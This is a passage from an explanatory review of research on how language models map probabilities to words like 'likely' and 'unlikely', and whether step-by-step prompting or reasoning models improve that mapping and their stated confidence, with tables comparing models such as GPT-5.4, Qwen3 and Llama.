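Higher empirical consistency therefore means that GPT-4's words agreed more often with a particular set of limits, which the prompt never mentioned, and not necessarily that its usage became more human. The improvement could be larger or smaller with limits based on a survey. Tang and colleagues could have avoided this problem by asking people the same questions, to see which words they choose for 12 heights out of 20. Because this task has no human benchmark, we can't tell whether the step-by-step prompt moved GPT-4 closer to human usage or further away.

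### Giving the model the answer to the calculation

If the calculation is the obstacle, giving a model the correct result should help at least as much as asking the model to calculate it. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, ran a test of this kind with nine models, from small open ones to OpenAI's GPT-5.4. They were interested in systems where a specialized model predicts a risk and a language model explains the prediction to a patient or the public.

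The researchers simulated each prediction by choosing the most likely value of the risk, from 5% to 95% in steps of 10, and how tightly the estimates should cluster around it. They then drew 100 estimates and put them into a prompt about floods, cancer, a severe drug reaction, a bet, restaurants or the northern lights. One flood prompt lists values such as 0.08, 0.06 and 0.12. The model had to choose one of seven words for the likelihood, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven phrases for the uncertainty, from "completely uncertain" to "completely certain". With 100 different predictions, six contexts, ten temperature settings and ten repetitions, the full design would give 60,000 answers per model.

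The main score measures whether stronger words go with higher values. It compares all pairs of answers that use different words and calculates the share in which the stronger word belongs to the higher value, with ties counting as half. The researchers then reduce the score if the model never used some of the words. If $w$ is the number of words it did use, the formula is

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{pairs in the right order}}{\text{all pairs}} \times \frac{\log w}{\log 7}$$

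Cerda-Mardini and colleagues call this score calibration, but it does not compare confidence with accuracy, so "ordering score" is a better name. They also measured how often a model gave the same word when it received the same prompt again.

| Model | Ordering score, likelihood | Ordering score, uncertainty | Same likelihood word on repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.96 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
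| Qwen3 32B | 0.78 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.70 | 0.11 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.94 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.67 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.93 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.96 |

DeepSeek-R1 7B and Gemma 3 4B were among the most repeatable models and had the lowest ordering scores for likelihood. Repeating the same word does not show understanding. The ordering score penalizes unused words, so repetition cannot earn a high score, and a model that used only one word would get zero.

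GPT-5.4 did far better than the rest on likelihood. It chose a single word for each of the ten risk levels, with stronger words for higher risks. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues also compared the words with published probability ranges, including the fixed scale of likelihood terms used in reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. GPT-5.4's words were an average of 8 percentage points from the middle of these ranges, compared with 24 to 41 points for the other models they list. The researchers leave open whether patients would understand the words in the same way.

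All the models did poorly on uncertainty, mostly alternating between moderate phrases such as "somewhat certain" and "somewhat uncertain". The scores may overstate this failure. Even in the most spread-out predictions, the standard deviation of the estimates was only about 7 percentage points, and in the tightest ones it was below 1. It's not obvious that any of these predictions should be called "completely uncertain". But a model that uses only two of the seven phrases can't score above 0.36, even if it sorts every prediction correctly. When the researchers scored the answers against the actual spread of the estimates, instead of the parameter that controls how tightly they cluster, GPT-5.4's score rose from 0.37 to 0.57 and Qwen3 32B's from 0.33 to 0.54.

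In the test most relevant to reasoning, Cerda-Mardini and colleagues added the most likely value and the clustering parameter to the prompt, so the models no longer had to work anything out from the 100 estimates. No model improved. GPT-5.4's results stayed the same, and several of the smaller models got slightly worse, although the scores varied less between contexts. The researchers conclude that the models struggle with turning numbers into words rather than with the statistics.

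This is reasonable evidence that a better number doesn't automatically lead to a better word. It is weaker evidence about calculation, because the likelihood task required hardly any. The 100 estimates were already probabilities, and they clustered within a few points of the value the researchers later added. Estimates such as 0.08, 0.06 and 0.12 show that the risk is low without any calculation, but in the heights example the prompt doesn't include the 60%, so the model has to count to get it. In the uncertainty task, the added parameter was a hypothetical sample size between 50 and 950, which is hard to translate into "highly certain" or "somewhat uncertain".

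Cerda-Mardini and colleagues did not compare prompts with and without reasoning. In their example prompt, they told the model to analyse the values carefully but answer with only the chosen words, and they used software to restrict the output to the required format. DeepSeek-R1 7B, a reasoning model, may have scored low partly because this restriction stopped it from writing out its usual reasoning first. GPT-5.4's lead is also hard to interpret, since it could come from the model's size, its training or reasoning that did not appear in the answer.

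Other tests on newer models cover only parts of the task. *IDEA* (2026), a framework for making decisions with language models, turns verbal probabilities into numbers, so the words must be in the right order. The paper tests this on pairs of cases in which one case has all the favourable factors of the other and at least one more. Three Qwen3 models gave the stronger case a word at least as strong in 87.6% of 7,680 pairs, and the larger models did better. But like monotonicity consistency, this test accepts equal words, so a model that always answered "likely" would score 100%. The round-trip test used by Petridis and colleagues covers models as recent as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, but it gives the model the number directly and so leaves out the calculation.

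No one appears to have published a repetition of Tang and colleagues' experiment on a model from 2025 or 2026. Counting 20 numbers should be much easier for current models than it was for GPT-4 in 2023, so telling them to work step by step may now do little to make the probability more accurate. A repetition would be more informative if it recorded the model's calculated probability as well as its word, and if people answered the same questions.

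## Does asking for an explanation make word meanings more human?

Petridis and colleagues asked 19 models what numbers various probability words stand for, first without asking for an explanation and then asking for one. When the models had to explain their answers, most varied less between runs, but as a group they still gave higher numbers than people do. The experiment is a weak test of step-by-step reasoning because the prompt put the number before the explanation.

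There was some reason to expect explanations to help. *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024), a survey of research on using language models to grade text, reports that having a model explain its ratings makes them more accurate and closer to human ratings. Putting a number on "unlikely" is a similar judgement, since it involves no calculation and answers are judged against what other people would say.

### The two prompts

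The experiment used eleven expressions, from "impossible" and "very unlikely" through "possible" and "even chance" to "almost certain" and "certain". It tested eleven models from OpenAI, the newest being GPT-5.5; Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus 4.5 from Anthropic; and five open models from Google, Meta, Mistral AI and Alibaba.

In the first prompt, the model had to estimate the probability that "the event described by the word" will happen and reply with a single whole number from 0 to 100. The prompt defined 0 as definitely not happening, 50 as a coin flip, and 100 as definitely happening. Petridis and colleagues added these definitions because some models had reversed the scale in preliminary tests. The second prompt was the same, except that the model also had to give a reason in three or four sentences.

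Each model received each prompt ten times for every word, for a total of 2,090 answers per prompt. The researchers compared the averages with those of Mosteller and Youtz, whose 20 studies mainly surveyed students, physicians, other medical workers and science writers.

### Numbers without an explanation

With the first prompt, the models ranked the words in the same order as people do. They also agreed almost perfectly on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain", but the prompt practically gave them those answers by defining 0, 50 and 100.

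"Possible" had the largest gap, with an average of about 51 for the models and 37 for people. The human average falls between a group who answer near 0 and a group who answer near 50, so the models may agree with the second group. Petridis and colleagues cite *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) as further evidence of this split, but that study asked 809 people about seven expressions, and "possible" was not one of them. Duan and colleagues also report that models attach less uncertainty to "possible" than people do, although their values depend on how often the models' answers were correct.

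For most of the other words, the models were only slightly higher than people. We can work out the size of the difference from pairs of opposites, because Petridis and colleagues report how far the two averages in each pair fall short of 100 when added together:

| Pair | Sum, people | Sum, models | Models higher by, per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| "impossible" and "certain" | 98 | 99.9 | 1.0 points |
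| "very unlikely" and "very likely" | 93 | 95.7 | 1.4 points |
| "improbable" and "probable" | 84 | 91.3 | 3.6 points |
| "unlikely" and "likely" | 85 | 95.7 | 5.4 points |

People's sums are below 100 because people don't treat "unlikely" as the mirror image of "likely". Mosteller and Youtz found that adding "very" or a negation roughly halves the distance to the end of the scale. If "likely" is 70%, it is 30 points from the top, so "very likely" should be about 15 points from the top and "unlikely" about 15 points from the bottom. "Likely" and "unlikely" then add up to 85, as in the table. The same rule puts "very unlikely" at 7.5%, which gives a sum of 92.5 for the pair with "very". The models' opposites are closer to mirror images, which makes them less human.

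The gap between models and people appears to be larger for negative words. On average, the models' figures exceeded the human ones by 2.1 points more for "unlikely" and "improbable" than for "likely" and "probable", although this result was borderline significant (p = .05) and the median was only 0.9. Combined with the sums in the table, it would put the models about 5.5 points above people on the negative words and 3.4 points above on the positive ones.

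The gap on negative words is smaller than the one between O'Brien's doctors and the University of Illinois respondents on "unlikely", so the choice of human benchmark could matter more than the models' bias. Petridis and colleagues acknowledge that people's usage may have changed since 1990. Mosteller and Youtz reviewed studies that found stable meanings over 20 years, but more than 35 have passed. Kucharski's quiz would give a newer comparison for the phrases the two studies share.

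If models also use the words as they interpret them, even a small bias would affect readers. It would make side effects seem rarer, as in the headache example, and would make a patient who read that recovery was "unlikely" too pessimistic.

### What changed with an explanation

Asking for an explanation made most models' answers more repeatable. For "very unlikely", every model whose answers had varied substantially with the first prompt gave less varied answers when asked to explain them.

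Asking for an explanation can make a model's answers more repeatable without making them more human. Suppose a model answers 20, 30 and 40 for "unlikely" in three runs without an explanation, and 30 every time with one. Its answers no longer vary, but their average is as far from the human figure as before. Petridis and colleagues found roughly this pattern. When asked to explain, the models still rated both positive and negative words significantly higher than people did (p < .01 for each).

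When asked for explanations, two of the smaller open models, Qwen 14B and Llama3 8B, appeared to diverge more from people on "possible" and "probable". Petridis and colleagues conclude that explanations make models differ more from one another, but they give no figure for the spread between models with the second prompt. The effect seemed stronger in small open models than in the leading commercial ones, so it may not apply to the systems most people use.

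The extra bias on negative words shrank in 13 of the 19 models. The change was significant (p = .006) in a test that compared each model with itself, which removes much of the variation between models. The count alone is weak evidence, since 19 coin flips would split 13 to 6 or more unevenly about one time in six. But the test also uses the size of each change, so the decreases must have been generally larger than the increases. It treats the 19 models as independent, although 11 of them come from one company.

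We also can't tell from this result whether the negative words became more human. The researchers measured the difference between two biases, and that difference can shrink because the bias on negative words falls or because the bias on positive words rises. Suppose a model was 6 points too high on "unlikely" and 3 points too high on "likely". If explaining its answer raised only the second figure to 6, the difference would disappear, but the model would be less human than before.

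### When explanations made answers worse

For a few combinations of model and word, the answers varied more when the model explained them, and the explanations give some idea of why.

GPT-5.4-nano, the smallest model in its family, had trouble with "impossible". In some runs it correctly gave a number near zero. In others it answered 50% because the prompt gave no further context, and at least once it reversed the scale and estimated a 90% chance. The definitions of 0, 50 and 100 were supposed to prevent these errors.

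The open model gpt-oss-20b made a stranger mistake with "certain" and "almost certain". In several runs, it estimated how likely the text of the prompt was to occur in ordinary writing. In one case, it gave "almost certain" a probability of 1%. Its explanation was that a sequence of words with such nested quotation marks would be very rare, and it did not use the meaning of the phrase.

The wording of the prompt may have contributed to both mistakes. It included the phrase "the event described by the word", but "impossible" doesn't describe an event, so a model that took the question literally had to guess the event. Belem and colleagues avoided this problem by putting each expression into a sentence about something specific, such as the colour of a car. Petridis and colleagues deliberately left out context so that a model's beliefs about a statement could not influence its number. They used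 only one wording for each prompt, so we don't know how many of these mistakes a clearer question would have prevented.

Several leading models, including GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, also became less consistent on "possible". Their answers were almost identical without an explanation but varied widely with one. Petridis and colleagues suggest that explaining may have brought out different readings of the word, which would resemble the disagreement among people. They did not test whether the numbers fell into two groups, as people's do, and ten answers per model would have been too few to tell.

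### The number came before the reason

Petridis and colleagues write that the second prompt lets the model explain its choice step by step before giving its final answer. But the prompt asked for a JSON object with a "number" field followed by a "reason" field, and it told the model to make the reason consistent with the number.

If a model followed this order and gave the number first, without reasoning silently beforehand, its explanation could not have influenced the number. JSON allows the fields in either order, so a model could have put the explanation first, but Petridis and colleagues don't report whether any did.

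The second prompt could still have changed the numbers, because the model reads the whole prompt before it writes anything. Besides asking for a reason, the prompt introduced a new output format and told the model to give the probability that the event *does* happen. That instruction again stated which way the scale runs, which might have made the answers more stable even if the model had never written a reason. The experiment can't separate the effects of these three changes.

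To test the effect of order, researchers need two prompts that ask for the same things in different orders. *Thinking Out of Order* (2026) contains such prompts for problems with numerical answers. One asks for the reasoning and then the result, while the other requires the model to give the result first and then explain it.

Research on images shows that a model's accuracy can depend on whether it answers before or after explaining. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) describes a system that picks the correct statement about an image and justifies its choice. Its developers put the answer first so that the model's reasoning about a wrong statement could not influence the choice. Compared with putting the justification first, this changed 39 of 500 answers from a 7-billion-parameter model. Of these, 29 went from wrong to right and 8 from right to wrong, so the error rate fell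 from 9.2% to 5.0%. With a 3-billion-parameter model, it fell from 14.2% to 8.2%.

The 2022 chain-of-thought experiments found the opposite, with reasoning helping only when it came before the answer. The effect can also depend on the model. In *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions* (2026), the order strongly influenced the answers of LLaVA, an open model that processes images and text. So if Petridis and colleagues had asked for the reason first, the numbers could have moved closer to people's or further from them. Neither image study involved probability words, so we can't tell from them which is more likely.

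### Some models may have reasoned anyway

Reasoning models can work through the question before they write any visible text, so the order of that text doesn't show whether they reasoned before choosing the number. Petridis and colleagues don't state which reasoning settings they used. They left the temperature at each provider's default and may have done the same with the reasoning settings.

OpenAI's default reasoning settings differ between models in the study. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-5.4*, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 do no separate reasoning unless the developer turns it on. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5 default to "medium", according to OpenAI's *Reasoning models* and *GPT-5 New Params and Tools* respectively.

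If the researchers kept these settings, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 could have reasoned silently with both prompts. Comparing the prompts would then show the effect of asking a model that has already reasoned to also write a short justification. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 would probably have written the number straight away with both prompts, so neither prompt would have tested reasoning before the answer. OpenAI recommends telling models that run without separate reasoning to "think" or outline their steps before answering, which the second prompt did not do.

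If GPT-5.4 wrote its numbers for "possible" before its explanations, the explanations can't have changed the numbers by bringing out different readings of the word. The request for an explanation may have done so, or the new format may have made the model less certain which number to write. Asking for the reasoning before the number would help to distinguish these possibilities, provided the researchers also fixed the reasoning settings.

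Reasoning that comes before the answer may not determine it either. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) argues that models can settle on an answer before they have finished explaining it. Putting the reasoning first would therefore let it influence the number, but not guarantee that it did.

### From numbers to words and back

For the round-trip test, Petridis and colleagues drew 30 random numbers between 0 and 100 and had each model turn every number into a word and back five times, for 150 trials per model. A model's score is its average round-trip error:

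$$\text{average error} = \frac{1}{150}\sum_{i=1}^{150} |x_i - \hat{x}_i|$$

Here $x_i$ is the starting number in trial $i$, and $\hat{x}_i$ is the number that came back.

A model that ignored the input and always returned 50 would have an average error of 25 points, so that is the baseline for a useless model. Even a good model can't reach zero, because it uses a limited number of words. If it converts those words back to only $k$ different numbers, it does best by dividing the scale into $k$ equal bands and returning the middle of the right one. Each band is $100/k$ points wide, and a random number within it is on average a quarter of that width from the middle, so the lowest possible average error is $25/k$.

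The table shows some of the results, from the lowest error in the study to the highest.

| Model | Average error | Different numbers returned | Lowest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.49 | 15 | 1.67 |
| GPT-5 | 4.63 | 17 | 1.47 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.02 | 9 | 2.78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.02 | 9 | 2.78 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.63 | 15 | 1.67 |
| GPT-4o | 7.05 | 14 | 1.79 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.81 | 12 | 2.08 |
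| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.02 | 14 | 1.79 |
| Gemma4 8B | 20.69 | 20 | 1.25 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 26.77 | 10 | 2.50 |
| Mistral 7B | 27.01 | 8 | 3.12 |
| Llama3 8B | 27.71 | 12 | 2.08 |

Larger models generally had lower errors than smaller ones from the same family. Gemma4 26B, for instance, had an error of 7.61, compared with 20.69 for the 8B version. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did slightly better than the larger Opus 4.5, but a difference of 0.6 points means little with 30 numbers.

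Four models, the bottom three in the table and Qwen 14B (26.31), did worse than the baseline of 25, but by less than 3 points. With only 30 random numbers, the error for always answering 50 could easily be 2 or 3 points above or below 25. The researchers therefore also shuffled each model's final numbers 5,000 times to see how often a random pairing with the inputs gave an error at least as low as the real one. This almost never happened for GPT-5.4-nano and Qwen 14B, so their answers depended on the input. Mistral 7B's result was indistinguishable from chance (p = .10), and Llama3 8B's was borderline.

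A model can respond to the input and still have a large error if it sometimes reverses the scale. If it describes 95 as "almost certain" and then translates the phrase back into 5, the error is 90 points, and a few such trials can outweigh many accurate ones. The researchers trace GPT-5.4-nano's problem mainly to the step from word to number, so it may have sometimes reversed the scale.

Gemma4 8B was also unusual in how much its wording varied. It used about three different words in five attempts at the same number, while GPT-5.4 nearly always chose the same one. Gemma's error still stayed below 25, so its words must often have converted back to roughly the right number. Using "unlikely" in one run and "improbable" in the next adds little error if both words stand for similar numbers.

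Petridis and colleagues did not repeat the round-trip test with explanations. The test's prompts asked for only a word or phrase in the first step and only a whole number in the second. The researchers write that explanations improve a model's internal consistency, but they mean that its numbers vary less between runs. A model's answers could be perfectly repeatable and still produce a round-trip error. If it always described 40 as "unlikely" and always translated "unlikely" as 15, the error for that number would be 25 points.

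The results are only weak evidence that silent reasoning reduces error. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5, which reason by default, had the two lowest errors, but GPT-5.4, which does not, was only about half a point behind, and the models also differ in their training. A better comparison would be to run the round-trip test on GPT-5.5 with and without reasoning, which developers can turn off.

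## Does step-by-step prompting improve a model's stated confidence?

Besides estimating the probability of outside events, such as a headache or a height below 99, a model can state how likely its own answer is to be correct, either as a number (numerical confidence) or in words (verbal confidence). In tests comparing prompts with and without reasoning, chain-of-thought prompting often improved calibration, meaning how closely stated confidence matches accuracy, on mathematics problems but did little for factual questions. Most of the improvement came from more correct answers, while the models' average confidence stayed at around 90% or higher.

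### Better answers or lower confidence

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gives 90% confidence every time and gets 50 right. It is overconfident by 40 points, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.40. The ECE would fall to 0.10 if reasoning helped the model get 80 right at the same confidence, or if the model still got 50 right but lowered its confidence to 60%.

The model that gets 80 right is more useful to a user, but its confidence is as uninformative as before, and it may be 40 points overconfident again on questions where reasoning doesn't help. The model that lowered its confidence still gives the same mediocre answers, but its confidence now better reflects how often they are right.

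A study that reports only ECE can't tell the two apart. If it also reports accuracy, we can estimate the average confidence, because the gap between average confidence and accuracy is never larger than the ECE:

$$\text{average confidence} \le \text{accuracy} + \text{ECE}$$

The two sides are equal if the model is overconfident or perfectly calibrated at every level of confidence. The sum is therefore a good estimate for models that nearly always state 80% confidence or more and are often wrong. For other models it is only an upper limit.

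### Factual questions

An early test of chain-of-thought prompting found no benefit. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) compared ways of getting confidence estimates from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 1, Claude 2 and Llama 2 70B. The questions were 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA, 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ and the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, which target common misconceptions.

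For numerical confidence, the model gave either its best guess with a probability between 0 and 1, or several guesses with a probability for each. For verbal confidence, it chose a phrase from a list running from "almost certain" to "almost no chance". The researchers converted these phrases into probabilities in two ways. One used the University of Illinois survey, and the other used the model's accuracy on separate questions. If 60% of its "likely" answers to those questions were right, "likely" counted as 60%.

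The table shows the ECE without any reasoning:

| Model and format | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, one guess with a number | 0.068 | 0.234 | 0.389 |
| GPT-3.5, four guesses with numbers | 0.054 | 0.065 | 0.203 |
| GPT-3.5, words with survey values | 0.062 | 0.166 | 0.306 |
| GPT-3.5, words with fitted values | 0.058 | 0.064 | 0.125 |
| GPT-4, one guess with a number | 0.024 | 0.201 | 0.350 |
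| GPT-4, four guesses with numbers | 0.041 | 0.056 | 0.198 |
| GPT-4, words with survey values | 0.051 | 0.148 | 0.241 |
| GPT-4, words with fitted values | 0.056 | 0.028 | 0.082 |

On SciQ and TruthfulQA, words gave lower error than a single number, even when the survey values were used to convert the words to numbers. Fitted values reduced the error much further, although the models' words were the same. A reader who interprets the words as the survey respondents did would get the less accurate figures.

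Tian and colleagues tested chain-of-thought prompting only on GPT-3.5 and only with numbers, so their result does not cover verbal confidence. In the main version, the model reasoned and answered in one message and gave the probability in a second. The right comparison is with a prompt that also used two messages but had no reasoning:

| GPT-3.5 prompt | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
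| Answer and number in one message | 0.068 | 0.234 | 0.389 |
| Answer, then number in a second message | 0.131 | 0.340 | 0.431 |
| Reasoning and answer, then number in a second message | 0.110 | 0.323 | 0.419 |

With reasoning, the error was 1 or 2 points lower than with the matching two-message prompt. It was 3 to 9 points higher than with the one-message prompt, but asking for the number in a second message without reasoning raised it even more. Two other chain-of-thought versions didn't help consistently. Tian and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought prompting does not improve calibration, which is fair for this model and these questions.

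The paper doesn't report accuracy for each prompt, so we can't separate the two effects. Accuracy probably changed little, since writing out steps rarely supplies a missing fact. The paper leaves open whether its findings hold for reasoning or arithmetic.

### Results by type of question

On arithmetic, the picture looks very different. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, report results for GPT-3.5 on five sets of questions. The plain prompt asked for an answer and a confidence, and the chain-of-thought prompt also told the model to analyse the question step by step. StrategyQA, one of the sets, contains general-knowledge questions that require several steps. Each cell below gives the plain prompt first and the chain-of-thought prompt second:

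| Questions | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy + ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics | 28% → 80% | 0.66 → 0.10 | 94% → 90% |
| Dates | 47% → 73% | 0.48 → 0.23 | 95% → 96% |
| StrategyQA | 66% → 68% | 0.26 → 0.22 | 92% → 90% |
| Professional law | 46% → 52% | 0.44 → 0.37 | 90% → 89% |
| Business ethics | 67% → 61% | 0.23 → 0.30 | 90% → 91% |

The estimated average confidence, in the last column, never changes by more than 4 points, even when accuracy rises by 52. On business ethics, accuracy fell by 6 points with reasoning and the error rose by 7. GPT-3.5 was about 90% confident whatever it was asked and whether or not it reasoned step by step. Xiong and colleagues reach the same conclusion from the individual confidence scores, which stayed between 80% and 100%.

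They also tried two more elaborate prompts. The multi-step prompt asks the model for a confidence in each step of its reasoning, and the researchers multiply these figures:

$$C_{\text{multi-step}} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} C_i$$

Five steps at 95% each multiply to 77%, so this method can lower the overall confidence even if the model is no less certain. The top-k prompt asks for the model's $k$ best guesses and a probability for each, without any reasoning. The next table gives the ECE followed by the AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

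| Questions | Plain | Chain of thought | Multi-step | Top-k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics | 0.66 / 0.65 | 0.10 / 0.55 | 0.22 / 0.60 | 0.20 / 0.59 |
| Dates | 0.48 / 0.65 | 0.23 / 0.57 | 0.26 / 0.72 | 0.26 / 0.74 |
| StrategyQA | 0.26 / 0.53 | 0.22 / 0.60 | 0.17 / 0.59 | 0.14 / 0.61 |
| Professional law | 0.44 / 0.50 | 0.37 / 0.49 | 0.27 / 0.49 | 0.17 / 0.59 |
| Business ethics | 0.23 / 0.55 | 0.30 / 0.56 | 0.27 / 0.60 | 0.12 / 0.73 |

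Chain-of-thought prompting had the lowest ECE on mathematics and dates, where it also raised accuracy most. It did not consistently improve AUROC. The apparent drop in AUROC on dates may not be real, since another table in the paper gives 0.57 for the plain prompt instead of 0.65.

On business ethics, top-k prompting lowered GPT-3.5's average confidence from around 90% to at most 79% without changing its accuracy, which was 67% with both top-k and the plain prompt. The AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.73, so having to spread its probability over several answers seems to have made the model's confidence more informative. On mathematics, top-k lowered the average confidence from about 94% to at most 42%, but only 23% of the answers were right. Chain-of-thought prompting would still be much more useful for solving a mathematics problem, even though it leaves the model overconfident.

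The advantage of top-k may not carry over to other models. In *DirEAG*, Xu, Zhu and Gao (2026) asked small open models for five candidate answers to grade-school mathematics problems. Mistral 7B's accuracy dropped from 53% to 7% and its ECE rose from 0.45 to 0.82. Qwen2.5 7B's ECE also got worse, from 0.22 to 0.30, although its AUROC improved from 0.71 to 0.86.

GPT-4 is the clearest case of good calibration without any discrimination. With the plain prompt, it had an ECE of 0.31 and an AUROC of 0.81 on the mathematics problems. With chain-of-thought prompting, it got 93.6% of the problems right and gave 100% confidence every time. Its ECE fell to 0.064, but its AUROC must have been 0.5 because every answer had the same confidence score, which could no longer help users find the errors.

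### Confidence in the reasoning itself

A single overall confidence figure might miss uncertainty that would show up if the model rated each step. Tanneru, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Natural Language Explanations of Large Language Models*, asked InstructGPT, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate each step of their answers to 100 questions from each of five mathematics and commonsense datasets. In one example, Jake has 17 peaches, 11 fewer than Steven. The answer restates the two facts, adds the numbers and gives each of these steps 100% confidence.

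The researchers also tested a second kind of explanation, in which the model rated how important each word of the question was to its answer. Across both kinds, stated confidence averaged 94.46%, and the researchers describe it as "almost always 100%". They don't report confidence separately for right and wrong answers, but if it was almost always 100%, many wrong answers must have received 100% too. The study had no prompt without an explanation, so we can't tell whether explaining raised the models' confidence.

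The reasoning did contain signs of uncertainty. Tanneru and colleagues rephrased each question or sampled several responses to it, and found that the written steps agreed more often when they led to correct answers. Xiong and colleagues got a similar result by running the chain-of-thought prompt five times and using the share of matching answers as the confidence. This raised GPT-3.5's AUROC on mathematics from 0.55, with stated confidence, to 0.93. So the model's answers varied when it was likely to be wrong, but its stated confidence hardly reflected this.

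### Do newer models behave differently?

Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *REHEARSE*, compared a plain prompt with one that added "Let's think step by step." They used academic multiple-choice questions, trivia and grade-school mathematics. The table gives averages over the three sets, again with the plain prompt first:

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy + ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
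| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.4% → 67.5% | 0.534 → 0.231 | 92.8% → 90.6% | 0.565 → 0.656 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52.0% → 80.6% | 0.452 → 0.151 | 97.2% → 95.7% | 0.558 → 0.663 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 75.3% → 76.0% | 0.159 → 0.179 | 91.2% → 93.9% | 0.721 → 0.736 |
| o3-mini | 87.1% → 87.0% | 0.101 → 0.105 | 97.2% → 97.5% | 0.720 → 0.712 |

Like GPT-3.5, Llama and Gemma gave far more correct answers with step-by-step prompting, but their confidence barely changed. Unlike GPT-3.5's, their confidence also became better at separating right answers from wrong ones, though 0.66 is still not very good. The extra instruction made little difference to the other two, which are reasoning models and already reason before answering.

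The gains are large partly because the starting point was weak. With the plain prompt, Llama got 12.8% of the mathematics problems right, compared with 85.1% when told to think step by step. The plain prompt probably kept it from writing out the arithmetic. A user whose chatbot shows its working without being told would see a much smaller improvement, or none.

Fang and colleagues' own method changes the model's stated confidence. Before the test, the model plays a quiz game that penalizes confident mistakes, and the researchers add a record of its results to every prompt. Adding this method to step-by-step reasoning reduced the average ECE from 0.166 to 0.130 without raising accuracy, which went from 77.8% to 77.4%. But the average AUROC fell from 0.692 to 0.677, so the models became less overconfident, but their confidence didn't get better at separating correct answers from wrong ones.

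Fang and colleagues cite *Asking Is Not Enough* (Kim and Kang, 2026) and *Unsupervised Confidence Calibration for Reasoning LLMs from a Single Generation* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) as showing that chain-of-thought prompting makes stated uncertainty more faithful on tasks that need a lot of reasoning. Their own results neither confirm nor contradict this, because they compare confidence with correctness, whereas faithfulness usually means that stated uncertainty matches how much the model's answers vary when it is asked repeatedly.

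### When reasoning changes the confidence

*Do LVLMs Know What They Know?* (Ding, Ni and Bi, 2025), a study of models that process images and text, shows both effects more directly. The models labeled each answer as certain or uncertain, so we can count the labels instead of estimating an average. The table covers Qwen2.5-VL, which takes images, on three sets of questions. The last row covers its text-only counterpart, Qwen2.5, on a written version of the Dyn-VQA questions, which require outside knowledge and several steps of reasoning.

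| Model and questions | Correct | Certain | Certain but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, MMMU Pro (expert-written questions) | 46% → 64% | 70% → 74% | 38% → 21% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, Visual7W (basic image questions) | 44% → 49% | 67% → 62% | 33% → 26% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, Dyn-VQA | 18% → 21% | 22% → 27% | 14% → 14% |
| Qwen2.5, Dyn-VQA as text | 29% → 29% | 21% → 55% | 10% → 30% |

On MMMU Pro, step-by-step prompting reduced overconfidence because the model got more answers right while being certain about as often as before. Its labels also became more useful. With the plain prompt, 46% of "certain" answers and 44% of "uncertain" ones were correct, so the label was almost no help in telling right answers from wrong ones. With step-by-step prompting, those shares were 72% and 43%.

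Text-only Qwen2.5 shows the opposite effect. Step-by-step prompting raised its accuracy by less than 1 point over the plain prompt, but made it certain more than twice as often and tripled the share of answers that were certain but wrong. Its labels still carried some information, since it was certain about 84% of its right answers and 43% of its wrong ones.

Researchers can isolate the effect on confidence by having the model answer first and then reason only about whether its answer is right, so that the reasoning can't improve accuracy. In one of Tian and colleagues' additional prompts, GPT-3.5 reasoned just before giving its probability, and its calibration did not noticeably improve.

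Ding and colleagues ran a similar test with three models on three sets of questions. In one of the nine combinations, Qwen2.5-VL on Dyn-VQA, reasoning about the answer cut the share of certain but wrong answers from 67% to 32%. In the other eight, the share of labels that matched the answer's correctness fell by as much as 10 points or rose by at most 2. The improvement for Qwen2.5-VL only partly undid a problem that the two-message format had created. When the model gave its answer and label together, without reasoning, only 14% of its answers were certain but wrong.

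Ding and colleagues suggest that seeing its own answer in the conversation makes a model more inclined to affirm it. Xiong and colleagues avoided this by presenting the answer as a "possible answer" in a new session and asking the model to analyse it before stating its confidence. Of the prompts they tried on GPT-4, this one most consistently outperformed the plain prompt. They did not test a new session without the analysis, so the benefit may have come from the analysis, the new session or both.

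## Do models trained to reason state uncertainty better?

Step-by-step prompts mostly left models' stated confidence at around 90%, whether or not the answers improved. Reasoning models write much longer texts in which they try other approaches, check results and revise earlier steps, so they have more chances to discover that an answer is doubtful. On factual questions, several stated lower confidence than comparable ordinary models without getting more answers right. But letting a reasoning model think longer brought little or no further improvement, and in one test its judgements became less like those of human experts.

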